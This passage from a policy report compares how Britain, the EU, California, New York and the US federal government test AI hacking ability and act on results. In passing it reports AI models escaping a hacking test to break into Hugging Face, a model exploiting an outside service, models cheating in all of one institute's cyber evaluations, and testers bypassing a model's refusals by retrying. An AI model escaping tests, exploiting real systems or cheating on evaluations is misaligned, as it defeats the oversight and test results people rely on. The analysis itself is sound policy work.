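SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but it defines these incidents narrowly. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. eWeek reports that Meta disclosed a similar case in August, in which a faulty set-up during a test by Irregular let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit an outside service.

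Neither case is known to have injured anyone or caused catastrophic damage, which rules out most of California's categories. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether either case fits. For officials who want early warnings, a simpler rule would require a report whenever a model under test gains unauthorised access to a real system.

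New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

An earlier version of New York's bill, passed by the legislature in June 2025, prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban. The ban would have given the state a reason to stop a release, although without an agreed test the courts would have had to decide what counted as unreasonable. Like California, New York now sets no required hacking test and no capability level of its own.

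### Testing across borders

Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so British and European testers need cooperation from abroad. The British and US institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share research, staff and access to models. Later that year they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The Kimi K3 assessment of July 2026 extended that work to a Chinese company's model.

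Britain's agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute, announced on 25 May 2026, appears to be more modest. AISI describes it as a plan to work together on best practice in evaluation and share research findings. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI safety in June. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings government testers together, met in Seoul to continue work on common practice.

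Common methods are useful even when they are not binding. If Australia and Britain use the same token budgets and report the same stages, each can rely on the other's results and avoid paying for the same test twice. The network also shares the difficult problem of models cheating, which AISI reported in July it had found in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A score that one institute has checked for cheating should not count the same as an unchecked score from another.

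Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Both could help governments that have no testers of their own, but those governments would still need access to the models, which depends on the developer and perhaps on the developer's government. Read literally, the US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have denied AISI's British staff access to both models. A British law could compel a company that does business in Britain to provide access, but the company might then face contradictory orders from the British and US governments.

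### Models that governments can measure but not recall

Open-weight models are an even harder case. AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 at most four days before Moonshot was due to publish the model's parameters, and neither institute had the power to make the company wait.

The results were mildly reassuring compared with those of the leading American models, so the lack of such a power did little obvious harm that time. But Kimi K3 had completed a simulated intrusion once, and NIST reported that four publicly released closed models had already done the same. The developers of those four could still restrict access to them, but Moonshot could no longer restrict access to Kimi K3 once it had published the model's parameters.

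The safeguards that remain after publication may be weak. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the AI Security Institute's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

The EU's power to order a recall would also do little against a criminal who had already downloaded an open model's parameters. The AI Act exempts some open models from part of its rules, but not those with systemic risk, so the Commission could still fine the developer or have the official copy removed. That could keep the model out of European companies' products.

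A test of an open-weight model is therefore most valuable before its parameters are public. AISI published its assessment of Kimi K3.1 Pro in December, the month after Moonshot released the parameters. Defenders could learn from the result what they faced, but it came too late to influence the release. A government could make testing before release a condition of doing business in its market. This requirement would work best on developers with customers or offices there and would have hardly any effect on a company willing to give up that market.

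If a developer refuses, officials can still use the months before an open-weight model matches the closed ones. They can get defenders access to the strongest closed models, pay for repairs to widely used software and help small organisations replace old systems. These measures work no matter who publishes the model, and they don't require cooperation from the Chinese or US government.

### From test to consequence in each jurisdiction

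The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Who tests hacking ability | Who sets the threshold | Power to obtain a model for testing | What can follow from a bad result | Missing link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AISI, by agreement | Nobody, in law | None | Public advice and suggestions to the developer | Power to demand a model, and a duty to act on the result |
| European Union | Developers, normally with outside evaluators; the AI Office can run its own tests | Each developer, under the code of practice | Yes, backed by fines | The Commission can ask for safeguards, restriction or recall, and fine a refusal | A common threshold for hacking ability |
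| California | Developers | Each large developer | None | The developer must follow its own published framework, or the attorney general can sue | An official test, a common threshold and a power to stop a release |
| New York, from January 2027 | Developers | Each large developer | None | Much the same as in California, with higher fines for repeat violations | The same three as in California |
| United States, federal | Government agencies, on models that developers volunteer | The government, in secret | None under Executive Order 14409 | Early access for the government and trusted partners | A duty to take part, and a duty to act on the result |
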